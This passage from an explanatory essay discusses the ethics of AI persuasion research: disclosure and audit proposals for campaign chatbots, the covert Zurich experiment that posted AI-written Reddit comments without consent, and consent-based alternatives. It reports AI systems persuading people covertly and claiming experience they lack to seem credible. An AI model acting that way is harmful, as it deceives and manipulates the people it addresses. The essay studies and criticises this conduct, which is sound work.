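*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* suggests using the advertising rules as a model for chatbots, so that a campaign would have to disclose its aim as well as its use of AI. The paper's trial supports the idea for campaigns that obey the law. Because a campaign could misstate its aim, the paper also argues that regulators should be able to audit these disclosures. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise think disclosure is not enough, and want audits of how AI systems make themselves seem credible, for example by claiming experience they don't have.

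### Rules for researchers

The covert Reddit experiment drew a strong reaction but led to only limited changes in formal research rules. The clearest change was the University of Zurich's promise to make ethics review stricter and consult online communities, which applies only to that university. Reddit's new limits on outside programs may have a wider effect, because they could also hinder researchers who only want to observe.

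Some defenders of covert experiments fear that strict rules will leave influence operators with better evidence than the public has. If realistic tests have to be secret, as the Zurich researchers argued, ethics committees will refuse them, but influence operators can run them without permission. The operators would then learn what works on real forums, while the public would have to rely on paid trials. Jaidka and Ahmed make a milder version of this argument when they warn against debating AI persuasion in the abstract while the systems keep developing.

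This argument depends on operators learning more than they probably do. An operator would have to run a randomised comparison over many thousands of posts to find out whether a profile helps. None of the exposed operations is known to have done this, and even the Zurich researchers had far too few posts for such a comparison.

Kalla's experiment with a stealth chatbot showed that secrecy and consent are also easier to combine than the argument implies. A forum could similarly invite members to sign up for AI-written replies at unannounced times over the next year, and tell them afterwards which replies those were. Researchers can also study existing material. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the released Reddit comments was exempt from ethics review because a machine had written all the comments.

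An experiment with volunteers would have its own problems. People who sign up may be more alert to AI than other members, and bystanders who read the threads would not have consented. The experiment would also need more posts than one forum could supply in a reasonable time, so several large communities would have to take part.
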